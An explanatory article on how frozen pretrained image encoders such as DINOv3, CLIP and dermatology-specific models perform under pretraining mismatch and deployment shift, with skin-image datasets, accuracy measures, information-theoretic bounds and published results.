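# Frozen pretrained image encoders under distribution shift: from ImageNet features to medical images

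## Frozen encoders, probes and two kinds of distribution shift

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the picture's features, embedding or representation. Developers train an encoder once on a large collection of pictures and release its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable values that determine its output. Researchers and hospitals then reuse it for their own tasks. Often they freeze the encoder, which means leaving all its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier, called the head, on the features.

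Distribution shift is a difference between the images at one stage of this process and the images at another. Suppose a hospital takes an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and trains a head to sort magnified images of moles by diagnosis. A patient then sends in a phone photograph of eczema. The photograph differs both from the pictures of dogs and furniture used to train the encoder and from the mole images used to train the head. These are separate problems that call for different remedies.

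### Pretraining

An encoder's own training is its pretraining, and the pictures in it are the pretraining data. In supervised pretraining every picture carries a label, and training adjusts the weights until the network predicts the labels well. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, give the quantity that training minimises, the cross-entropy loss, which comes down to

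L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of pictures, yᵢ is the correct label of picture xᵢ, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to that label. ImageNet in its usual form has roughly one million pictures in 1,000 classes. After training, users discard the last layer, which outputs the class scores, and take the output of the layer beneath it as features.

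Two network designs are common. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and combines neighbouring pixels first. ResNet-50, a version widely used in medical research, outputs 2,048 features. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into patches of fixed size and relates every patch to every other from the first layer. "ViT" refers only to the architecture. Some ViTs are pretrained on ImageNet labels and others with the methods below.

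Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, because the training task comes from the pictures themselves. The main examples are DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, both from Meta. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same picture, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Part of the student's input is masked, so the student has to match the teacher from incomplete information. *Do Segmentation Encoders Learn Diagnostic Representations?* (Guinea-Pérez, 2026) lists the LVD-142M collection as DINOv2's pretraining data. For DINOv3, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion of them for balanced coverage. They added images similar to those in chosen datasets, as well as ImageNet itself, and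 a tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet images. The largest DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion weights, and Meta also released smaller versions trained to imitate it.

A third method trains on images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known example, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers) between the encoders' outputs for an image and its own caption, and lowers it for an image and another image's caption. Several medical encoders are trained the same way. MONET aligns skin images with text from the medical literature, according to *ADAPT* (Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu, 2026). DermLIP is another open image-text encoder for dermatology. MedSigLIP covers a wider range of medical images, and *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a linear classifier for skin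 disease trained on the frozen MedSigLIP encoder.

DINOv3 and CLIP are general-purpose encoders, pretrained on broad collections of mostly non-medical images. MONET and DermLIP are domain-specific encoders, pretrained on images from the field where they will be used.

### The head, the linear probe and fine-tuning

Write g for the encoder and h for the head. The whole classifier is then h(g(x)), where x is the image. With g frozen, the features z = g(x) never change, and training only has to find h. The simplest head is a linear probe, a single linear layer, usually fitted by logistic regression. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a melanoma?" it has the form

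p(yes | x) = σ(w · z + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The probe multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability passes one half where w · z + b = 0, which is a flat surface in the space of features. A linear probe therefore works well only if a flat surface comes close to separating the classes. For K diagnoses the probe has one weight list and one constant per diagnosis, and divides each exponential by their total:

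p(k | x) = exp(w_k · z + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · z + b_j)

With seven diagnoses and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, a linear probe has 14,343 parameters to fit, compared with about 23.6 million in the frozen network. Researchers usually penalise large weights to keep the probe from memorising a small training set. Sağlam and colleagues try seven penalty strengths and keep the one that does best on separate validation images. Some heads are slightly larger, such as the small multilayer network that Guinea-Pérez uses.

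Fine-tuning means further training of the encoder's own weights on the target task, usually together with the head. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and φ for the head's, and ℓ is the loss on one image, the two procedures are

frozen encoder: minimise Σᵢ ℓ(h_φ(g_θ₀(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over φ

fine-tuning: minimise Σᵢ ℓ(h_φ(g_θ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over φ and θ, starting from θ = θ₀

Fine-tuning an ImageNet network was the standard method in medical imaging when Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Transfusion*. Fine-tuning can adapt the features to the task, but it requires repeated forward and backward passes through the whole network for every training image, and the hospital ends up with a separate copy of the encoder for each task.

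Freezing avoids both problems. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extracts the features, saves them to disk, then runs logistic regression on the saved file. *CanViT* (2026) does the same with DINOv3, so the encoder finishes running before probe training begins. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) extracted features from four encoders on four skin datasets in one session on a free cloud GPU, and everything after that took minutes on CPUs. The trained head can also be far smaller than the frozen encoder. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head of about 2.1 million weights on the largest DINOv3, or roughly one trainable weight for every 3,200 frozen ones.

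Freezing the encoder also helps when labels are scarce. Sağlam and colleagues note that only part of a large collection of skin images may have reliable labels for a given task, since expert annotation is slow and expensive. With a few hundred labelled images, it is easier to estimate a few thousand parameters than tens of millions. One frozen encoder can also serve many heads, because a single pass through the network gives features for every task. Siméoni and colleagues consider this saving in computation essential on small devices.

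### The skin image collections

Dermoscopy, or dermatoscopy, is the examination of skin through a lit magnifier, often with a fluid or polarised light to cut reflections. The images look unlike ordinary photographs of skin. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, gathered 10,015 of them over 20 years from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The images fall into seven classes of pigmented lesion, which do not include eczema. There are 6,705 images of nevi (ordinary moles), 1,113 of melanomas and only 115 of dermatofibromas (harmless nodules). Pathologists confirmed 53% of the diagnoses.

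HAM10000 is available through the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). ISIC says the archive has over 500,000 public images, and *IMA++* (2025) counts more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images among them. Researchers mostly use the subsets ISIC released for its yearly competitions, such as ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 images.

The other three collections consist of ordinary photographs. Diverse Dermatology Images, or DDI, comes from Stanford University and has 656 images of 570 patients, each with a biopsy-based diagnosis and a skin-tone label. Clinic staff typically took the pictures with a smartphone from about six inches away. The Skin Condition Image Network, or SCIN, is closest to the eczema case. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) showed advertisements to Americans searching for skin complaints on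 a mobile device and received 10,408 usable images. Rashes, skin infections and contact dermatitis make up over 70% of the collection, and growths under 5%. The labels are dermatologists' opinions based on the pictures and any symptoms the contributor reported, without biopsies.

Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions from two online atlases. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) added labels for Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale from lightest to darkest skin that originally described how skin reacts to sun. A dermatologist who checked 504 of the images found 69% clearly diagnostic of the stated condition and 3.4% wrongly labelled. The set also contains many near-duplicates, and a copy of a training image in the test set makes a classifier look better than it is. *When Annotation Patterns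 Are Learned* (2026) keeps 11,394 of the images after removing near-duplicates.

### Measures of accuracy when a class is rare

Plain accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. On HAM10000, a classifier that labels every image a nevus has an accuracy of 67%, even though it cannot distinguish nevi from other lesions.

Balanced accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. The nevus-only classifier labels all of one class correctly and none of the other six, so its balanced accuracy is 14%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores, which also count false positives. For each class, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of images correctly given that label, FP is the number wrongly given it, and FN is the number of images in the class that were given a different label. The table applies these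 definitions to three hypothetical classifiers on the HAM10000 counts.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every image a nevus | 67% | 14% | 0.11 |
| Labels all 115 dermatofibromas nevi, no other errors | 99% | 86% | 0.86 |
| Labels 1,000 nevi dermatofibromas, no other errors | 90% | 98% | 0.87 |

The second classifier misses every dermatofibroma, but this barely lowers its accuracy. The third detects them all, but nine in ten of its dermatofibroma diagnoses are wrong. These false positives clearly lower its macro-F1 while barely affecting its balanced accuracy.

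AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no questions and is computed from the classifier's scores instead of its labels. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Melanomas make up 11% of HAM10000, so a classifier that gives every image the same low melanoma score is right 89% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

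These measures behave differently when the mix of diseases changes. If one disease becomes rarer but the classifier treats each class exactly as before, balanced accuracy and AUROC stay the same. Macro-F1 falls because false alarms make up a larger share of the classifier's predictions of that disease.

### Pretraining mismatch and deployment shift

Three sets of images matter for a frozen encoder: the pretraining data, the head's training images, and the images the model receives after deployment. Pretraining mismatch is the difference between the pretraining data and the images of the target task. Deployment shift is the difference between the head's training images and those received after deployment.

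The hospital with the ImageNet encoder has both kinds of shift. Raghu and colleagues describe the mismatch between ImageNet and medical images in general terms, noting that an ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas a medical diagnosis often depends on small local variations in texture. The deployment shift comes from the change of camera and the change of disease. The change of disease is worse because a head trained on HAM10000 has seven outputs, none of them for eczema. Its seven probabilities always add up to one, so it will diagnose a patient with eczema as having some pigmented lesion. Its confidence in the wrong diagnosis depends on its calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right.

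Pretraining mismatch can occur without deployment shift, as it would if the hospital used its mole classifier only on moles, with the same dermatoscope and the same sort of patients. The encoder would still be one made for everyday photographs. Kunwor and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a different encoder, a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 and then froze. They fitted a new probe to SCIN images from 70% of the patients and tested it on the remaining patients, so its training and test images came from the same collection. Even with the new probe, balanced accuracy was only 0.21 over seven broad categories of disease, where guessing would give 0.14. The same encoder had reached 0.62 over eight classes on the dermoscopic images. Part of the drop must come from SCIN being a harder task, since the best of their four encoders reached only 0.36 with the same kind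 of probe.

Deployment shift can also occur alone. An encoder pretrained on a wide range of skin images, including many dermatoscope images of moles and many phone photographs of rashes, suits tasks on either kind of image. A head trained only on moles will still fail on eczema, and the fix is to label some eczema photographs and train another head.

Groh and colleagues nearly isolate this shift with real data. They used the same encoder in every run, VGG-16, an older ImageNet network in which only 1.07 million of 135 million weights were trainable. When they trained on skin types 1 and 2 alone, accuracy over the 114 conditions was 15.9% on type 3, 14.2% on type 4, 10.1% on type 5 and 9.0% on type 6. With a random split of all the images, type 5 had the highest accuracy of any type, 28.9%, so it was not inherently harder. The random split also had more training images, which explains some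 of its higher accuracy but not why accuracy fell steadily with distance from the training skin types.

A change of source does not always lower performance, though. In the same study, training on one atlas and testing on the other gave 27.4%, better than the 20.2% from the random split. Swapping the two atlases gave 11.4%, with a training set less than a third of the size. The amount of training data and the difficulty of the test images can matter more than the change of source.

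Larger drops appear when several things change together. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) trained a network on HAM10000 to tell malignant from benign lesions and tested it on an early, 440-image version of DDI. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.65, and sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the network flagged, fell from 0.68 to 0.04. Sensitivity fell much more because the cut-off between "benign" and "malignant" was set on the old images, and nearly every score on the new ones landed on the benign side. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it does not reflect that failure. Some of the loss occurred because DDI is a harder test, made up of lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to biopsy. Excluding the uncommon diseases raised AUROC only to 0.71.

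The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* also reports that the balanced accuracy of the best algorithm in the ISIC 2019 competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on images closer to the variety seen in clinics, and that diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found the highest AUROC values in specialist clinics and the lowest with smartphones. Deployment shift affects any classifier whose training images differ from those in use, so neither result is specific to frozen encoders. With a frozen encoder, the hospital can train a new head with little compute, but if the encoder has discarded the details that distinguish one rash from another, no head can recover them.

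## Why a mismatch limits what a frozen encoder can support

A head works only with the features it receives. If an encoder turns a picture of eczema and a picture of ringworm into the same features, every head will give the two patients the same diagnosis. Pretraining adjusts the encoder to preserve the differences between pictures that help lower the pretraining loss. Other differences may survive by accident or disappear.

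### The information argument

Write R*(X) for the lowest average loss that any rule could reach from the image X, and R*(g(X)) for the lowest that any head could reach from the features g(X). The whole classifier h(g(x)) is itself a rule that starts from the image. The best rule on images therefore does at least as well as the best head on features:

R*(g(X)) ≥ R*(X)

This holds for any loss, any number of labels, and any kind of head, including very large neural networks. It also holds for a fine-tuned encoder, but fine-tuning can narrow the gap by changing g, whereas the gap is fixed when the encoder is frozen.

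For the cross-entropy loss, Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, gives the exact size of the gap:

R*(g(X)) − R*(X) = I(Y; X | g(X))

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image contains about the label Y beyond what the features contain. It is zero when the probability of every diagnosis is the same given the features as it is given the image.

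The inequality leaves open how much a given encoder discards. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, work out an extreme case with linear networks. The network first learns to predict one linear function of the input, and a new head then has to predict another, at an angle θ to it. If pretraining starts from very small weights, all the features end up as multiples of the pretraining function, so the head can only rescale that one function. With n labelled examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is

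sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ) / (n − 2)

More labels shrink the second term but not the first. At an angle of 30 degrees, the error never falls below a quarter of the error from always predicting zero, and at 60 degrees it never falls below three quarters. The inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, so comparing the two sets of images would reveal no difference. Tahir and his co-authors also prove that common measures of distance between datasets need not track how well features transfer.

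Real encoders learn many functions at once and discard less. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial images that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one attribute at a time, then used linear probes to decode all three from the frozen layers. The trained attribute became easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The others became harder to decode but stayed above chance. In another experiment, where shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode in some layers of AlexNet than before training. Pretraining can therefore weaken even a useful cue if an easier one also predicts the label.

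Networks trained on ImageNet show the same partial loss. They tend to classify objects by texture, but in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), linear probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. The cues a network uses to classify are therefore a poor guide to what its features contain. Both studies used everyday or artificial objects, so neither measures how much of a skin lesion's texture the features retain.

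### A worked example

Suppose every image has a shape s and a texture t, each equal to +1 or −1 with even odds and independent of the other. The encoder outputs two features:

z₁ = s + noise

z₂ = 0.1t + noise

Each noise term is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A real encoder always gives the same output for the same picture, so the noise represents everything else that changes the features, such as lighting and pose.

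The best head for shape checks whether z₁ is positive. It is right unless the noise flips the sign of z₁, so its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84%, where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below a. The best head for texture checks the sign of z₂ and reaches Φ(0.1) = 54%. No head can exceed 54%, because a larger z₂ always makes texture +1 more likely and the best cut-off is zero. If a person can see the texture plainly in the original picture, the lowest possible error is 0% from the image and 46% from the features. Raising the coefficient on t from 0.1 to 1 increases texture accuracy to 84% and leaves shape accuracy unchanged.

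The weak feature limits accuracy because its signal is small relative to its noise. A head cannot fix this by multiplying the feature by ten, since that gives t plus ten times the noise. If the encoder output exactly 0.1t, with no noise, a head could enlarge the feature and classify every texture correctly. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) analyses a related model, in which a logistic head takes a single frozen feature as input and the head's accuracy depends on how well pretraining recovered the hidden signal.

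The weak feature also takes more labels to use. If a head only has to learn which sign of z₂ goes with which texture, 100 labelled images give it the correct pairing 84% of the time. Otherwise it learns the reverse pairing and does worse than guessing. With a coefficient of 1, a single labelled image gives the same 84%.

### Lost, unreadable or short of labels

A linear probe can score badly even when the features contain enough information to determine the label. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, each +1 or −1, that are equal when the texture label is +1 and differ when it is −1, with all four combinations equally common. A linear boundary classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, and logistic regression assigns every image a probability of one half. A head that multiplies the two numbers classifies every image correctly.

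"Usable information" is the part of the information that a particular family of heads can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the idea with an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plans. A reader who can't decrypt the message learns nothing from it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to features, which may hold a great deal of information about a label in a form too nonlinear for a simple head to extract.

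A good encoder loses some of the detail in an image, but a hospital may still do better training its head on the encoder's features than on raw pixels. A linear probe can use very little of the information in pixels. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that features create no new information and only make existing information easier to use.

Some evidence suggests that linear probes miss usable information in large encoders. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, kept CLIP frozen and added a small two-layer network before the linear classifier. Accuracy on photographs of house numbers rose from 63.4% to 78.2%. Only the larger head was also trained on ten altered copies of each picture, so the extra layers may not explain the whole gain.

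The remaining possibility is that the classes are linearly separable but the hospital has too few labels to find the boundary. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separated this problem from the others in 169 self-supervised encoders. They divided a probe's error into four parts:

- approximation error, which remains even with the best possible weights for the chosen network and head
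- usability error, which arises because pretraining did not make the classes linearly readable
- probe generalisation error, from training the head on limited labels
- encoder generalisation error, from pretraining on a limited set of images

The usability part of the error was estimated by subtracting the training error of a fully supervised network of the same design from the probe's error on its own training images. Usability was the largest part in older encoders, but probe generalisation is the largest in recent ones. Reducing one can increase the other. When the probe had all the ImageNet labels, a wide ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV reached 76% accuracy, compared with 74% for a large vision transformer pretrained with MSN. With three labels per class, the ResNet reached only 37% and the transformer 63%. A hospital with 30 labelled eczema photographs could therefore choose the wrong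 encoder if it relied on a ranking based on a million labels. All these tests used ImageNet, mostly with encoders also pretrained on ImageNet, so they do not show which part is largest on medical images.

Medical studies often don't go far enough to show which of the three causes explains a linear probe's poor result. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear probe on SuPreM, an encoder for CT scans, detected abnormal kidneys with an AUROC of 0.605. Fine-tuning the encoder raised this to 0.840. The scans clearly contained the information, but the probe received only the features averaged over the whole volume. The detail may have been missing from the features, lost in the averaging, or present in a form that a linear probe could not use.

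A few experiments can help a hospital work out why a frozen encoder performs poorly. If accuracy is still climbing as the hospital adds labels, it should collect more. If a larger head does much better on the same features, the linear probe was limiting accuracy. If neither helps but fine-tuning does, the encoder has probably discarded useful information, although no experiment can rule out that some untested head would work. When Kunwor and colleagues tested a skin cancer encoder on phone photographs, its balanced accuracy was 0.19 with ten labels per category and 0.21 with the full training set, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the poor result.

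### Five kinds of mismatch

"Mismatch" covers several differences that can occur separately. The most visible is in image statistics, such as colour, sharpness, magnification and framing. For example, a dermoscopic image shows one well-lit lesion filling the frame, while a phone photograph may show a whole forearm in poor light.

The pretraining and target classes can differ even when the images look alike. For example, pretraining on thousands of phone photographs of acne and warts does not specifically teach an encoder to separate eczema from ringworm.

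Some tasks also require finer distinctions than others. Telling a mole from a rash takes less detail than telling a melanoma from an ordinary mole. Estimating a probability also takes more detail than giving a yes-or-no answer. A rule that only names the more likely class can treat a 51% chance of cancer like a 99% chance, but a doctor needs to know the difference. Sevetlidis proves that an encoder which keeps only what the coarser task needs must fall short on the finer one. In his simplest test, features that recorded only the more likely class gave the same 75% accuracy as the full input, but their log loss was worse (0.562 against 0.504), by the amount his formula gives.

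Sevetlidis then trained a small classification network with a deliberately narrow, noisy output and froze it. Fine-tuning lowered its log loss from 0.516 to 0.500 without changing its accuracy. The proof requires the encoder to be compressed in this way, but a large encoder with hundreds of features may also keep the finer distinctions. Sevetlidis did not test medical images or estimate how common the problem is.

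The pretraining objective can be wrong for the task even when the pretraining images match the task's images. Stuhr and Brauer (2022), in *Don't miss the mismatch*, saved networks at successive stages of pretraining, trained a new linear head on each, and compared the final stage with the best earlier one. One network learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, using computer-generated images of coloured objects in a room, and the heads were trained on the same dataset. By the end of pretraining, accuracy at naming the object's colour had fallen 59.7 percentage points from its best, while accuracy on orientation had fallen only 0.5 points. Colour does not help predict rotation, and the untrained network gave the lowest loss for floor, wall and object colour.

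Random changes to images during pretraining matter for the same reason. Contrastive pretraining pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. If the alterations include random colour changes, the network learns to ignore colour. In Stuhr and Brauer's test, accuracy on object colour fell 6.5 points below its peak when pretraining included colour changes, and did not fall when they were left out. This could plausibly be a problem in dermatology, where redness and pigment help with diagnosis.

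The drop was much smaller in the study's one medical test, on PCam, a set of small tissue images with and without tumour. A contrastively pretrained ResNet-18 reached 96.3%, and the final network was on average 0.4 points below the best stage, with no drop in some runs. The drop was larger in very small networks. A network trained to restore colour lost 5.0 points with 16 features and none with 4,096.

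The last kind of mismatch is in breadth. An encoder pretrained on a narrow collection of images learns to make a few distinctions, while one pretrained on a broad collection learns to make many, most of which are irrelevant to any single hospital.

These differences can favour different encoders. Kunwor and colleagues compared their skin cancer encoder with DINOv3 on the phone photographs in SCIN. The cancer encoder had trained on skin images, while DINOv3 had trained without diagnostic labels on broader data that included many ordinary photographs. DINOv3's balanced accuracy was 0.10 higher on SCIN, but the cancer encoder led by 0.15 on the dermoscopic images. Kunwor and colleagues describe specialisation as a "lossy projection", in which training to separate melanomas from moles discards information that separates eczema from ringworm. That fits the information argument, but the encoders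 also differed in architecture, number of features and amount of pretraining data, so the 0.10 difference cannot be attributed to breadth or any other single cause.

Guinea-Pérez compared DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, with MedSAM2, a medical version of SAM2, which was trained to outline objects. MedSAM2 was trained on medical images, but its objective does not match diagnosis, because outlining a lesion does not require identifying it. DINOv2 had the higher macro-F1 on all five skin datasets, but its lead was clear only on ISIC 2020. On the other four, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. MedSAM2 did slightly better on average than the original SAM2, so the medical images seem to have helped a little. The study does not support the idea that medical pretraining images guarantee better diagnostic features, and it only weakly supports the idea that a general-purpose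 encoder is better.

### A bound based on class means

A low pretraining loss does not guarantee useful features. An encoder that outputs zero for every picture makes any two copies of a picture agree perfectly, but its features are useless. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that linking a self-supervised loss to later classification error requires extra conditions on how the pretraining data relate to the target task.

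Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, propose one such condition. They assume that the pretraining pictures belong to hidden classes, and that contrastive pretraining draws its matching pairs from the same class. Let μ_c be the average feature list of class c in the pretraining data and μ′_c the average for the corresponding class in the target task. The shift is δ_c = μ_c − μ′_c, and no class shifts by more than a distance ε. The head is a "mean classifier", which scores an image against each class by multiplying its features by that class's average and adding up the products. For two classes the bound is

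target loss ≤ (pretraining loss − τ) / (1 − τ) + sampling error + 2KBε

Here τ is the probability that two randomly drawn images belong to the same hidden class, B is the maximum length of a feature vector, and K is the steepest slope of the loss. The sampling error shrinks as the number of pretraining images grows.

The last term comes from a change in the score g(x) · (μ_a − μ_b), which the mean classifier uses to compare classes a and b. Moving to the target averages changes this score by g(x) · (δ_a − δ_b), which is at most 2Bε, and the loss changes by at most K times as much. Alvandi and Rezaei print this term with a minus sign, but by their own derivation it is a penalty that adds to the loss. For a class with no counterpart in pretraining, as eczema might be, they add a further penalty proportional to the distance between the new class's average and the nearest weighted average of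 the old ones.

The proof uses the target task's class averages but still draws the images to be classified from the pretraining classes. It therefore does not cover a full move from everyday photographs to dermoscopy, where the individual images change too. The result is also only an upper limit, so a large ε need not hurt. For example, if a new camera moves every class average by the same amount in the same direction, δ_a − δ_b is zero and the classes remain as distinct as before.

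Alvandi and Rezaei tested how accuracy changes with feature shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. They pretrained a ResNet-34 on the clean pictures and measured how far each corruption moved the average features of each class. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the shift grew. It also fell with a second encoder, for which they used clusters of unlabelled features instead of known classes. The classifier kept the averages from the clean pictures, so the experiment tests deployment shift and does not show how well a new head would do after training on the corrupted pictures.

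They also used PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The table shows their results for a self-supervised ResNet-50, with each class average computed from five labelled pictures.

| Type of picture | Shift of class means | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.43 | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| Paintings | 4.65 | 74.9% | 23.6% |
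| Cartoons | 5.50 | 71.7% | 36.7% |
| Sketches | 7.72 | 65.4% | 26.1% |

Two-class accuracy falls steadily as the shift grows, but seven-class accuracy does not. Cartoons have the highest seven-class accuracy despite having the second-largest shift. Four types of picture are also a small sample. A hospital might use the measured shift as a warning sign, but nobody knows the hidden classes of an encoder like DINOv3, and neither test included medical images.

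### Universality and label efficiency

Shi and colleagues show that there is a trade-off in using a broad encoder, which seems the obvious remedy for mismatch because it keeps features for many tasks. In their model, each of T tasks depends on r features, of which s are common to all the tasks and r − s are private to that task. An encoder pretrained on data from a single task keeps that task's features at full size and drops the private features of the others. A head for another task can then use only the common features, so its error stays high however many labels it gets.

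An encoder pretrained on an even mixture of all T tasks keeps every feature, but its total output is limited, so it shrinks the private ones. Suppose half of a task's features are private and the two halves matter equally. The private features shrink by a factor of √T, and the error bounds with m labelled examples grow in proportion to

√(r/m) for the single-task encoder

√(Tr/m) for the mixed encoder

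The mixed encoder needs T times as many labels to get the same guarantee. With 100 tasks, a private texture feature has a coefficient of 0.1, as in the worked example. Unlike that example, this model has no noise, so a head can recover the feature fully by using large weights. However, a head that can use large weights can more easily fit chance patterns in a small training set. More labels solve this overfitting problem, but they could not solve the problem in the worked example.

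Shi and colleagues looked for the trade-off between universality and accuracy on a target dataset by pretraining a ResNet-18 on increasingly varied data. They began with CINIC-10, which resembles the target, CIFAR-10, and added house numbers, traffic signs and finally small ImageNet images. With all four datasets, the average accuracy of linear probes across the pretraining datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 76.4%.

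In another comparison, every head had all the CIFAR-10 training labels:

| Pretraining data | Linear probe | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 88.4% | 93.6% |
| + house numbers | 85.2% | 93.4% |
| + traffic signs | 82.1% | 93.4% |
| + small ImageNet pictures | 75.6% | 92.9% |

Fine-tuning almost removes the drop. In theory, the penalty for breadth shrinks as the number of labels grows. A drop of nearly 13 points on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training labels, therefore suggests that the small ResNet-18 was also losing detail, or storing it in a form that a linear probe could not use. A much larger encoder may have room for both kinds of feature, so the size of this drop can't be used to predict the size of any drop in DINOv3.

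The trade-off is sometimes a reason to prefer a dermatology encoder to a general-purpose one, but Shi and colleagues did not test medical images, where the comparison is less clear. Their narrow encoder was pretrained on a large collection that closely matched the target, whereas a dermatology encoder usually has far fewer pretraining images than DINOv3, and those images may show moles when the patients have rashes.

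## How well natural-image features classify other images

A linear probe on the frozen DINOv3 distinguishes thousands of plant and animal species with about 90% accuracy, but the same kind of probe confuses three standard views of a fetal brain. Some of these results are explained by how little the images resemble everyday photographs, which is the reason medical researchers often give for such failures. How finely the classes are divided and the choice of pretraining data also matter.

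### Sketches, corrupted images and fine-grained classes

Siméoni and colleagues tested deployment shift by training a linear probe on ImageNet photographs and running it unchanged on other pictures of ImageNet's classes. The table compares the largest DINOv3 model with DINOv2 and with Perception Encoder, which was trained on images paired with text. Figures are percent correct, except in the last row, which shows error scores.

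| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 81.1 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Sketches | 65.4 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Difficult photographs (ObjectNet) | 66.4 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Corrupted photographs (lower is better) | 24.1 | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Some of these test sets cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it is safer to compare models within a row than test sets within a column. DINOv3 leads DINOv2 by only 1 point on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but by 10 points on renditions and nearly 13 on ObjectNet.

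Encoders of different sizes show the same pattern. The smallest DINOv3 vision transformer has 21 million weights, and the largest of those trained to imitate the full model has 840 million. They score 87.0% and 90.3% on ImageNet photographs with corrected labels, but 60.4% and 90.0% on renditions. The pretraining method also matters. A large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scores 89.6% on the ImageNet photographs after supervised training on ImageNet labels, and the same design trained to imitate DINOv3 scores 88.9%. On renditions, the supervised network scores 58.4% and the other scores 81.3%. Choosing between these encoders by ImageNet accuracy would therefore miss most of the difference between them.

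DINOv3 was pretrained on more than a billion Instagram images, which probably include many drawings and paintings. Sketches differ from the photographs used to train the probe, but the encoder may have been pretrained on similar images. These results therefore don't show that DINOv3 can handle pictures unlike any in its pretraining data.

Siméoni and colleagues also trained new probes on other datasets, which tests the effect of a mismatch with the pretraining data. The results show that frozen features can support very fine distinctions. DINOv3 averaged 93.0% on twelve small datasets, with 99.7% on flowers, 97.0% on cat and dog breeds, 92.4% on bird species and 88.2% on aircraft models. On iNaturalist 2021, which covers about 10,000 species, it reached 89.8%, the highest of any encoder they tested.

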